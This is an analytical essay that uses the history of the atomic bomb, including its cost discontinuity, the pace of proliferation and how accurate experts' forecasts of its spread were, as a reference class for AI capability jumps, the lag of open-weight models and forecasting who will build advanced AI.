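Another objection to the finding about cost is that dollars per ton of TNT does not measure what was new about the bomb, which was that such a weapon was possible at all. After August 1945 a single aircraft could destroy a city, which had previously taken a bombing campaign with fleets of aircraft. A government could not get this new ability by spending $25 million on TNT. One comment on Paul Christiano's *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* suggests measuring the time needed to destroy each target instead. Grace concedes part of the objection, saying that the cost-effectiveness of delivery may have jumped even though that of production did not, because one plane and crew could carry an atomic bomb, while conventional bombs with the same total explosive power needed many.

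Christiano tried to measure the cost of destruction rather than the cost of energy. He used an estimate that firebombing cost about $10,000 per person killed, and assumed that an atomic bomb killed about 100,000 people. Killing that many people by firebombing would therefore have cost about $1 billion, so the wartime bombs were roughly competitive even with their whole development cost included. He estimates that by 1950 nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper than firebombing. By his measure, the change took around five years and was neither a single leap nor the continuation of an old trend.

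According to Alexander, Yudkowsky objects that progress tends to look smooth only afterwards, once people know which measure to plot. Nobody in 1938 was forecasting the future of war from the price of TNT. Anyone who searches long enough after the event will find some measure that did not jump, so the claim that something was continuous is almost impossible to disprove. Physics would have been a much better guide, because physicists could compare the energy released by uranium and TNT as soon as they understood fission. The energies in Grace's table imply that complete fission of uranium releases about 17 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT.

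This reply is right about the bomb, but it applies to both sides, because a person who wants to find a jump can also search for a measure that has one. AI Impacts gives the example of weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street, which rose sharply when her household discovered a particular grocery store. To avoid this, forecasters have to say before the event which consequence they care about and how they will measure it.

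### What AI scores show

AI Impacts examined trends in AI chess and image recognition and found no substantial discontinuity in either. Progress in chess was smooth enough that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. Both trends predate today's language models, and some recent scores seem to have risen much more abruptly.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. When ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, launched it on 25 March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup by early September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

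The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3%.

Other measures moved much less over the same months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown steadily by about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

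| Measure | Start | End | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1%, March 2026 | 70.3%, November 2026 | more than 70 times |
| OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 | 2 times |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 | about 17 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | October 2025 | November 2026 | about 2.7 times, at Epoch AI's rate |

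Chips are an input to AI, so their steady growth does not prove that AI's abilities grew steadily. Test scores measure those abilities more directly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores for two models from autumn 2026, Inkling 2 Small and Gemini 4 Argon. They scored 96.5% and 98.5% on the oldest version of the ARC-AGI test, 81.7% and 91.3% on the second version, and 2.6% and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Someone following only the older versions would have thought the two models were fairly close in ability.

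Some of the jump on ARC-AGI-3 comes from how testers run the models. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when ARC Prize used a setup that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions. Constantin (2026) makes this point in the title of *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol had scored badly on the puzzle games even though it had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

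Pass-or-fail scoring can also turn steady improvement into a sudden rise. Suppose a project has 50 steps and an agent must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes about 0.5% of projects (0.9^50). At 98% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 61%. This is a reason to expect sharp rises on tests like the Remote Labor Index. Those rises would still be real, because a client needs the whole project finished, just as a general in 1945 cared about destroying a whole city.

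AI Impacts' method gives a rough estimate of the size of the latest rise on the Remote Labor Index. Anthropic's table lists GPT-6 Astra, which was available by September 2026, at about 21%. A rise from 2.5% to 21% in 11 months is about 1.7 percentage points a month. At that linear rate, the rise from 21% to 41.3% would have taken 12 months, but it took two, so the discontinuity is about ten months. If the trend is exponential, the discontinuity is about six weeks. If another model had already beaten 21% by September, the discontinuity was smaller.

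This is far less than 7,000 years, partly because AI was already improving quickly and partly because the score cannot go above 100%. On the straight-line trend, even a perfect score in November would have represented less than four years of progress. ARC-AGI-3 can instead exaggerate a jump, because its earlier trend was only months long and began near zero, and dividing by a rate close to zero can make almost any rise look like decades of progress. To detect a jump as large as the bomb's, forecasters would need a measure with a long history and no ceiling, such as the amount of professional work that a dollar buys.

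## How fast the bomb spread to other states

The United States was the only nuclear power for 49 months, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Eight more states had built one by the end of 2006. Forecasters have more events to work with from this spread, called proliferation, than from the first bomb, but the count depends on how they define getting the bomb.

### What counts as getting the bomb

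The easiest rule is to count a state as nuclear-armed from its first nuclear test, because a test has a definite date and other governments usually detect it. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) instead counts a state once it has a nuclear explosive it can deliver, whether or not it has tested one.

| State | First test | Years after the first American test | Complication |
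|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 | none |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7.2 | none |
| France | February 1960 | 14.6 | none |
| China | October 1964 | 19.3 | none |
| India | May 1974 | 28.8 | no deliverable weapon until later |
| Israel | none admitted; suspected September 1979 | 34.2 | probably armed since the 1960s |
| South Africa | none | – | armed in the 1980s, then disarmed |
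| Pakistan | May 1998 | 52.9 | probably armed much earlier |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 61.2 | none |

India called its 1974 explosion peaceful and did not turn the device into a weapon. It therefore counts as a nuclear state from 1974 if states are dated by their first test, but only from 1988 by the dates that Jo and Gartzke use.

Israel has never confirmed that it has the bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in the Encyclopedia of Military Science's *Proliferation, Nuclear*, notes that Israel is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons since the 1960s. Wikiversity's *Forecasting nuclear proliferation* instead uses the suspected test of 1979 as the date. It also mentions a claim that France and Israel worked together so closely that the French test of 1960 in effect created two nuclear states.

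South Africa built a small arsenal without testing it and dismantled it in the early 1990s, so it counts as a state that has acquired the bomb but not as one that has it now. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union collapsed, and later handed them over to Russia. Our World in Data leaves all three out because they never had operational control of the weapons. Excluding them is right for estimating how fast states learn to make a bomb, since none of the three had made one.

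Eight states have openly tested the bomb. Including Israel brings the number that have ever had it to nine, South Africa makes ten, and the three states that inherited weapons make 13. Ten is the best figure for most purposes.

### How many states tried

Of the roughly 31 states in Bleek's dataset that explored nuclear weapons, 16 or 17 launched a programme and ten acquired a bomb they could deliver.

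Two almost identical summaries of Bleek's paper give different middle figures. Harvard's gives 17 programmes, while the one from his own institute's research centre gives 16. Neither explains the difference. In a news story for the institute, Eva Gudbergsdottir attributes the 16 to the paper's introduction. The most likely cause is that Bleek reclassified a borderline state between drafts and one summary kept the old number. Such cases are common in this field. Wellerstein lists Australia among the countries that pursued weapons, but Jo and Gartzke say it had no programme of its own because it only took part in Britain's.

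The discrepancy hardly affects the base rate. Ten successes are 63% of 16 programmes or 59% of 17. As a share of the 31 states that explored nuclear weapons, they are 32%. But a figure near 60% is probably too high for a programme that starts today, because only three of the ten projects that Hymans dates from 1970 or later succeeded.

### The pace, and the gap since 2006

Nine states followed the United States in the 61.2 years between July 1945 and North Korea's first test, an average of one every 6.8 years. No state is known to have followed in the 20.2 years since. If new nuclear states had kept appearing at random at the old average rate, the chance of a gap that long would be

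e^(−20.2 / 6.8) ≈ 5%

The result varies with the counting rule.

| Rule | Followers by October 2006 | Average gap | Chance of no newcomer since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open tests only | 7 | 8.7 years | 10% |
| Open tests, plus Israel | 8 | 7.7 years | 7% |
| Every state that built a weapon | 9 | 6.8 years | 5% |
| The same, plus the three that inherited weapons | 12 | 5.1 years | 2% |

The last row exaggerates the slowdown, because the Soviet collapse alone accounts for three of the followers. The 5% is also a little too low, because nine arrivals give only a rough estimate of the old rate. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the chance to about 8%, or (61.2 / 81.4)^9. If only open tests count, the longest gap is the 24 years between India's first test and Pakistan's, not the present one. The spread has probably slowed, but chance could still explain the present gap.

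The claim that no new state has acquired nuclear weapons since 2006 also needs checking against Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked in June 2025 and again in 2026. Iran is not known to have a weapon as of early December 2026. *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime* (Frank von Hippel and Seyed Hossein Mousavian, nuclear-news, 2026) cites official American assessments that Iran stopped its weapons programme in 2003 and has not resumed it.

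Inspectors can no longer confirm this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, the part of its stockpile closest to weapons grade, but that figure dates from 13 June 2025, and EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is. In November 2026 the agency's head repeated that it did not know where the material was, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026). The agency also did not know the exact location of an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan, as The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported. Iran has meanwhile raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90%, writes Stephen N R, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb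 while inspectors are kept out?*

The count for recent years is provisional because states can hide their weapons programmes. South Africa revealed its bombs only after it had dismantled them, and Iraq hid a large programme until just before the Gulf War. A yes-or-no count also misses states that stop just short of building a weapon. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) argues that this threshold is increasingly important for policy. If several states could finish a bomb within months, a long period with no new nuclear states would be a less reliable guide to the years ahead.

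### A model in which the spread slows down

The Wikiversity essay, which draws on work by Spencer Graves and Douglas Samuelson, tries to forecast how many more states will get the bomb. It uses a Poisson model, which treats new nuclear states as random events that occur at some average rate per year. One version keeps the rate constant. The other lets it change by the same percentage every year:

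ln(rate) = a + b × (years since July 1945)

If b is negative, the spread is slowing. The essay fits both versions to first tests up to early 2020, counting Israel from 1979 and leaving out South Africa. The constant-rate version gives one new nuclear state every 9.3 years (eight in 74.8 years). The data show a decline in the rate, but it is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). A constant rate would produce a trend at least that strong about one time in five.

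The essay averages the two versions, weighting each by how well it fits the data, with a penalty for the extra parameter in the second. The constant rate gets 79% of the weight and the changing rate 21%. The combined model gave a 40% chance of at least one new nuclear state by 2025 and a 94% chance by 2093, with a median forecast of about 16 nuclear states in that year. A more flexible model, which lets the rate follow more complicated curves, lowers the 2093 probability to 73% and the median to between 14 and 15 states. Its forecast range is very wide, with almost no further spread at the lower end, and a small share of its simulations end in arms races involving many countries.

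No new nuclear state had appeared by 2025, an outcome that was somewhat more likely than not under the combined model. Fitting the same two versions to data up to December 2026 raises the weight on the changing-rate version from 21% to about 28%. The constant-rate version implies one new nuclear state every ten years. The changing-rate version, in which the spread is slowing, implies one every 33 years at the current rate. The chance of at least one new nuclear state over the next decade is 63% under the constant-rate version and 23% under the changing-rate version, for a weighted average of about 52%.

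That average depends heavily on the penalty for the extra parameter. Without the penalty, the slowing version would get about 78% of the weight, and the chance of a newcomer within a decade would fall to about 32%. Eight events are too few to show which version is right, so a forecaster has to ask why the spread slowed.

### Why so few states followed

Scarce fissile material explains the pace of the bomb's spread better in the early years than in recent ones. According to Wellerstein, the supply of raw materials was the main limit on the first Soviet bomb, and American officials had tried to secure the rights to all the significant uranium deposits known at the time. Material later became easier to get. Gas centrifuges made enrichment cheaper and easier to hide, and the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. If scarce material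 had been the main obstacle, the spread should have sped up. But Wikiversity cites an estimate by Toon and colleagues that 32 more states had enough fissile material for a weapon in 2003, and at most one of them, North Korea, is known to have built a bomb since.

Researchers disagree about whether civilian nuclear technology encourages proliferation. Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that states with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons or, if they did seek them, to succeed. He argues that reactors attract scrutiny from foreign intelligence agencies and make a state more vulnerable to sanctions. Matthew Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that states that received even help with training scientists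 were more likely to pursue the bomb and to get it. The two studies measure different things, and a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to sign such agreements, so Fuhrmann's result is weak evidence that technology creates the desire for a weapon.

The bomb spread more slowly after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in March 1970. If Israel built its bomb in the 1960s, five states followed the United States before the treaty, or one every 4.9 years. Four more have done so since, or one every 14 years. Of those four, only North Korea had joined the treaty before it built a weapon, and it withdrew before its first test.

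States that wanted a bomb had good reason not to sign the treaty, so this is weaker evidence for the treaty than it looks. The gaps between first tests show no sign that the treaty made a difference, according to Wikiversity. Inspections have also failed, as in Iraq. The IAEA's technical aid may even make proliferation more likely, according to a finding by Brown and Kaplow (2014) that Gartzke and Kroenig describe in their introduction to a set of studies on proliferation.

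The case for alliance guarantees is stronger. Gartzke and Kroenig also report that Bleek and Lorber (2014) found evidence that a nuclear power's promise of protection reduces a state's incentive to build its own bomb. South Korea gave up its project after such a promise. Guarantees would also help explain why rich American allies with advanced nuclear industries, such as Japan and Germany, have not built their own weapons. If so, the low rate of spread depends on allies still believing the promises. In July 2026, Japan's defence minister called for a discussion of nuclear policy without taboos, according to *全球核风险多点升温* (2026) in the Chinese magazine 环球杂志.

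Most governments never wanted the bomb enough to try. Only about 31 of the world's roughly 190 states explored building one, and almost half of those stopped before launching a programme. Many states have faced serious threats without building a bomb, so a threat alone is not enough to make a state build one. This weakens Wikiversity's objection that motives are plentiful because nearly every nuclear state was responding to a threat.

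The evidence best fits a mainly political explanation, in which few leaders want the bomb badly, and alliances and the risk of getting caught discourage some of those who do. If so, the annual hazard could rise quickly if politics changed. Von Hippel and Mousavian argue that any country facing a threat like the one President Trump made in April 2026 to destroy Iran's "civilization" would want a nuclear deterrent. A model based only on the dates of past tests would not reflect such a change until another state tested a bomb.

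### The first follower's lag, beside the lag in AI

People who ask how long the first developer of advanced AI would stay ahead usually want to know how soon the second would follow. The nuclear case gives a delay of 49 months, from the American test in July 1945 to the Soviet one in August 1949. This is a single, unusual observation. Soviet spies had given their government a fairly complete picture of the Manhattan Project, but Soviet officials did not fully trust the information and had their own scientists replicate it. Britain, which had worked on the American project, tested its first bomb 87 months after the American test.

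The leading AI companies are much closer together. Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many tests into one score. In its May 2026 data, Google first passed 156 points on 19 February 2026, OpenAI on 5 March and Anthropic on 16 April, a span of eight weeks. The differences between their scores are smaller than the index's margin of error.

More research exists on the lag of open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download and run the models. The best open-weight models are Chinese. The newest measurement of the lag is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high on an index of test results. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score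 of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day each day, and will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The Soviet lag was 1,505 days, about 16 times Kimi's lag of 93 days on 3 December.

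Other measurements of open-weight and Chinese models mostly find longer lags. They come from Epoch AI, including a list of studies in its *Open-weight models*, and from two government bodies that test AI, the American CAISI and the British AISI.

| Source | Published | What is compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Best open-weight model, general index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Best open-weight model, cyber skills | 6–7 months |
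| AISI | July 2026 | Best open-weight model, cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, general capabilities | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | undated | Best Chinese against best American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |

Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as catching up and which tests are used. Epoch AI gets a lag of four months by counting an open-weight model as level with an older proprietary one unless the older model is significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag grows to six months. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison based on 17 tests, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch AI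 suggests that the makers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to public tests. If so, Raschka's three-month estimate probably understates the lag in general ability.

All of these figures also leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company held a model for three months before release, a measured lag of three months would really be six. The nuclear figure avoids this problem because it measures the time from one test to another, and the first American test was not public either.

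The lag may also change. In July 2026, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months earlier. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese developers could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of American limits on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation, like Soviet atomic spying, lets a follower benefit from the leader's success without repeating all of the research.

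When progress is fast, a lag of a few months can be a large gap in ability. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. And once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run it, as they could with Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day its weights came out. The bomb never spread this way, because each new nuclear state had to get its own fissile material and build its own weapons. The ninth state to follow the United States did so after 61 years.

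## How well experts forecast the spread

Since 1946, people have been predicting which states would get nuclear weapons, and most of those predictions are now old enough to check. Forecasts of which countries and companies will build advanced AI are too new to score, so the nuclear predictions are a useful guide to how such forecasts tend to go wrong.

### Kennedy's figure

The most quoted forecast came from President Kennedy on 21 March 1963, when four states had the bomb. When a reporter asked about the stalled talks on banning nuclear tests, Kennedy replied that "unless we are successful, there may be 10 nuclear powers" by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He then described a future president facing a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. The actual number was about six in 1970 and seven in 1975.

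Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, treats Kennedy's statement as a prediction and calls it a liberal estimate. He also takes the 15 to 25 to be new nuclear states, although Kennedy included the four that already existed. Robert Gard, a retired American general, calls the statement a warning in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (2012) and points out that Kennedy was arguing for a test ban at the time. Within weeks of the statement, the Medford Mail Tribune (1963), an Oregon newspaper, had noticed that Kennedy discussed only the hazards of failure, not his hopes of success.

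Kennedy's wording supports Gard's view. The forecast applied only if the test-ban talks failed, and in August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning all tests except underground ones. Kennedy also gave no probability. The count of seven nuclear states in 1975 is therefore very weak evidence about whether he was right, and his figure is a poor example of a failed forecast.

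Kennedy forecast more new nuclear powers than his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who had told him a month earlier to expect at least eight within a decade, or 12 nuclear powers in all by 1973. McNamara thought many more might follow as the cost of a bomb fell. Kennedy may not have taken his number from McNamara, since he had already spoken of 10 to 20 more nuclear nations in a 1960 election debate.

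### Long lists and wrong dates

Yusuf compared six decades of declassified US intelligence estimates and published expert forecasts with what happened. Forecasters named far too many states. If every country they ever ranked as a leading suspect had built the bomb, there would have been at least 19 nuclear powers by 2009. The table below shows how many of the states named in five lists from Yusuf's survey ever built a bomb.

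| Forecast | States named | Ever built a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 1957: able to build one within a decade | 3 | 1 (France) |
| McNamara, 1963: new nuclear powers within a decade | 8 | 4 (China, India, Israel, South Africa) |
| US intelligence, 1966: India soon, three others later and only with outside help | 4 | 3 (India, Pakistan, South Africa) |
| Leonard Beaton, a British scholar, 1966: new nuclear powers by 1995 | 24 | 2 (Pakistan, South Africa) |
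| CIA, 1975: states with the potential and the incentive | 10 | 2 (Pakistan, South Africa) |

The four government lists contain 25 names, ten of which (40%) were right. Beaton was right about 8% of the states he named. This fits Yusuf's finding that outside experts were more alarmist than the intelligence agencies. But the 40% figure overstates the government's accuracy, because South Africa is counted three times and a forecast counts as right however late the state built its bomb. Of the eight states McNamara named, only China and Israel had a bomb within his ten-year forecast period.

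Four years before publishing his long list, Beaton had forecast with John Maddox that most states able to build a bomb would keep choosing not to. China's test in 1964 seems to have changed his mind. The CIA also raised its forecast after India's test in 1974. Its analysts had identified one likely new nuclear state in 1966, and in 1975 they identified ten. Each test was evidence mainly about the state that carried it out, but forecasters raised their estimates for many other states.

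Yusuf also finds that every state that acquired nuclear weapons had already appeared on at least one forecaster's list. This is only limited evidence of skill, since a forecaster who names enough countries will miss very few. North Korea is on none of the five lists above, but it only began its project in about 1980, and forecasters named it well before its first test.

Forecasters also got the dates wrong, in both directions. In 1948, American analysts thought that the Soviet Union could have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably have one in mid-1953. A report they circulated five days before the Soviet test of August 1949 still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date, which was almost four years too late.

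Experts at first expected China to take more than a decade from 1957 to get nuclear weapons. In 1960 they correctly predicted a test between 1962 and 1964, but in 1962 they decided it might come several years after 1963 because Soviet aid had slowed. They also expected China to use plutonium. In 1963 they thought it would not have enough enriched uranium until 1966 at the earliest, but the bomb China tested in 1964 used enriched uranium.

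Analysts' estimates in 1963 and 1966 pointed to an Indian test in 1967 or 1968, but the test came in 1974. India had dropped its first project in 1966 and did not authorise another until 1972, so a change of intent probably explains much of this error. In the Soviet and Chinese cases, by contrast, analysts had underestimated how fast a determined government could work.

Yusuf complains that almost none of these forecasters explained their methods. Most also said only that a state "could" or "might" get the bomb, which makes their forecasts hard to score.

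### A study with probabilities

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected probability forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997, which he, Karvetski and colleagues scored in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Four of the first group and 11 of the second were specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread, and the others were well-educated generalists. Each group received a list of 21 candidates, nearly all of them states, and gave the probability that each candidate would openly declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these questions closed in 2022.

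India, Pakistan and North Korea did so. India was on only the 1988 list and the other two were on both, so the answer to five of the 42 questions was yes within 25 years, a base rate of 12%.

The researchers used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

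| Horizon | Specialists | Generalists | Always forecasting the true base rate | Always forecasting no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Over five years, the specialists did no better than someone who predicted that nothing would change, but over 10 and 25 years they beat even a forecaster who knew the true base rate in advance. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the states that went nuclear and 9% to those that did not, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. In 1997 the same people also forecast changes to national borders, and the specialists in border disputes and secession did no better than the generalists.

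To test whether the nuclear specialists had succeeded by predicting proliferation too readily, Tetlock and colleagues counted how many forecasts above 50% failed to come true. The share was 23% for specialists (15 of 66) and 45% for generalists (37 of 83). A more common definition of the false-alarm rate divides the false alarms by all the cases in which nothing happened. By that definition the two groups were nearly equal, at 1.9% (15 of 789) and 2.2% (37 of 1,683). The specialists' skill was mainly in giving high probabilities to the states that did go nuclear. Leaving out forecasts of exactly 50%, they put those states above 50% in 51 of 69 forecasts (74%), compared with 46 of 111 (41%) for generalists.

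Both groups still expected too much proliferation in the long run. Their forecasts were about right at ten years but about six percentage points too high on average at 25 years, a much smaller error than Beaton's.

The researchers acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The samples were small, the specialists were self-identified, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, which is too coarse for rare events, and 65% of answers were zero. The researchers deliberately chose slow-changing subjects and describe themselves as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history."

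The main significance test is also flawed because it treats 126 scores as independent evidence, although each country supplies three overlapping scores and only three of those countries ever went nuclear. The specialists' advantage remained when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had got the bomb. Even so, the study is better evidence that long-range forecasting skill is possible than of how large that skill is.

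In 1997 one forecaster reasoned that "many states can build the bomb but powerful forces deter them," which suggests where that skill came from. This person worried most about South Asia and thought North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that a few questions would reproduce most of the specialists' judgments. One is about what the state is already building, namely whether it has an active weapons programme. The others are whether it thinks its survival is at risk, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, force or aid could make it stop.

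### Why the lists were too long

Yusuf blames the long lists mostly on analysts who confused the ability to build a bomb with the wish to have one. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that "no country has resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was able to. But Canada had not made any, though Beaton and Maddox thought it had been able to since 1957. Also in 1960, the National Planning Association, an American research group, ranked countries by their technology and industry and found 12, including Belgium, Italy and Switzerland, that could make plutonium weapons within five years.

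Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, traces experts' overestimates of nuclear spread partly to the word "proliferation", which comes from biology, where cells multiply by themselves. He argues that the metaphor leaves out politics and makes each new nuclear state look like the start of a chain reaction. By his count, ten states have built nuclear weapons, while 28 had nuclear ambitions and gave them up. He says experts remember the states that unexpectedly built a bomb and forget those that unexpectedly stopped.

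This criticism is less fair to the intelligence agencies than to outside experts. In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961), American analysts wrote that Sweden was unlikely to decide whether to build a bomb before 1963, and they estimated when it would first test one if it then chose to go ahead. Rostow (1964), in *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, told his colleagues in the US government to look at the specific factors affecting each country's decision.

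McNamara also rated each country's motivation as high for China, moderate to high for Israel, moderate for West Germany, and low or unclear for the other five on his list. Of the eight, only China and Israel had a bomb within ten years. But India and South Africa, both rated low or unclear, had each built one by the early 1980s. These few cases are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that a government's intentions are a fair guide to whether it will build a bomb within a decade and become a poor one over longer periods.

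The other explanation is that the forecasts frightened governments into policies that prevented the spread they predicted. Some officials hoped for this. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which reported to President Johnson in 1965, advised that a major American effort had a good chance of stopping or slowing the spread. Yusuf thinks that earlier intelligence estimates may have encouraged Kennedy and Johnson to pursue arms control, though he also finds periods when presidents ignored the intelligence agencies.

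States with little outside protection help distinguish between the two explanations. If American policy was all that held states back, these states should have built the bomb. Pelopidas gives the example of Egypt, which lost a war to Israel in 1967, had no firm Soviet guarantee and was learning more about Israel's nuclear programme, yet gave up its nuclear ambitions in the early 1970s. France and Britain built the bomb despite American protection.

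Timing is another way to test whether forecasts changed policy, because a forecast cannot have caused a policy that came before it. The NATO guarantee to West Germany was older than the alarm of the early 1960s. In 1960 American analysts predicted that European allies would do without the bomb as long as they trusted that guarantee. Canada and Sweden were also holding back from building the bomb by 1962, before the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

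South Korea is a better case for self-defeating forecasts, since it dropped its project in 1975 after the United States promised to protect it. But the CIA's list naming South Korea dates from December 1975, probably too late to have caused the promise. The most convincing evidence would be one document showing that American pressure reversed a government's decision to build a bomb, and another showing that a forecast prompted the pressure.

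Most of the countries that analysts listed never started a weapons programme, so neglect of intent probably explains most of the wrong forecasts. Policy may explain why a smaller number of more serious candidates, such as South Korea, did not get the bomb. The split between these explanations is uncertain, since a government that never started because it expected American opposition would look the same as one that never wanted the bomb.

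### Forecasting who will build advanced AI

If the main mistake was to count every country that could build a bomb, a list of every country with enough chips, electricity and engineers to build advanced AI will also include too many that won't. Many governments might prefer to buy access from a foreign company, as many preferred an ally's protection to a bomb of their own. But the 40% success rate of the government lists is probably too low for AI companies. Most governments had little use for a nuclear weapon, whereas a company can sell a better model, and several companies are openly trying to build advanced AI. For them, the ability to build it is likely to be harder to come by than the desire.

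If alarming forecasts do change policy, forecasters should say which policies they are assuming. A prediction that Chinese companies will catch up with American ones by a certain year depends on whether the United States keeps its limits on chip exports. The forecaster could give one probability with the limits and another without them, and later score the one that applied. McNamara's memo to Kennedy named both cases in its title, "The Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons with and without a Test Ban Agreement".

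Alarm can also make a forecast come true. Fear of a German bomb hurried the United States into building its own, and a prediction that a rival is close to advanced AI could lead more governments to try to build it. The nuclear forecasts of the 1960s predicted a spread of weapons that both superpowers wanted to prevent. Forecasts about AI often predict that a rival country will develop it first, which is more likely to speed up development.

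The Tetlock study gives only weak grounds for trusting AI specialists' forecasts 10 or 25 years ahead. The nuclear specialists did well on a subject that changed very little from decade to decade, while the leading AI companies can overtake one another within weeks. Border specialists had no advantage, even though borders also change slowly. AI forecasters can still copy the study's format by naming a developer and giving the probability that it will reach a defined level of ability by a stated date. They would also have to say whether running a model that someone else trained and released counts as having built it.

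## What eighty-one years without wartime use imply about the risk of use

Forecasters can count nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons after the United States, but no wartime uses since August 1945. Since hardly anyone believes that the risk of use is zero, forecasters have to add an assumption to the record to estimate it.

### What counts as non-use

The record of non-use runs from the bombing of Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, and only a nuclear detonation against an enemy would end it. Threats, alerts, conventional attacks on nuclear sites and the more than 2,000 nuclear tests do not count as use, and neither would an accidental explosion on a state's own soil. One small weapon fired at a warship would count, as would a terrorist's bomb.

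As of early December 2026, no nuclear weapon had been used in war since 1945. On 3 December IPPNW (2026), an international physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, told a United Nations conference about the victims of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the test sites, and mentioned no later attack. In November, headlines on Newsweek's *Nuclear weapons* page described an American nuclear strike on Iran only as a possibility.

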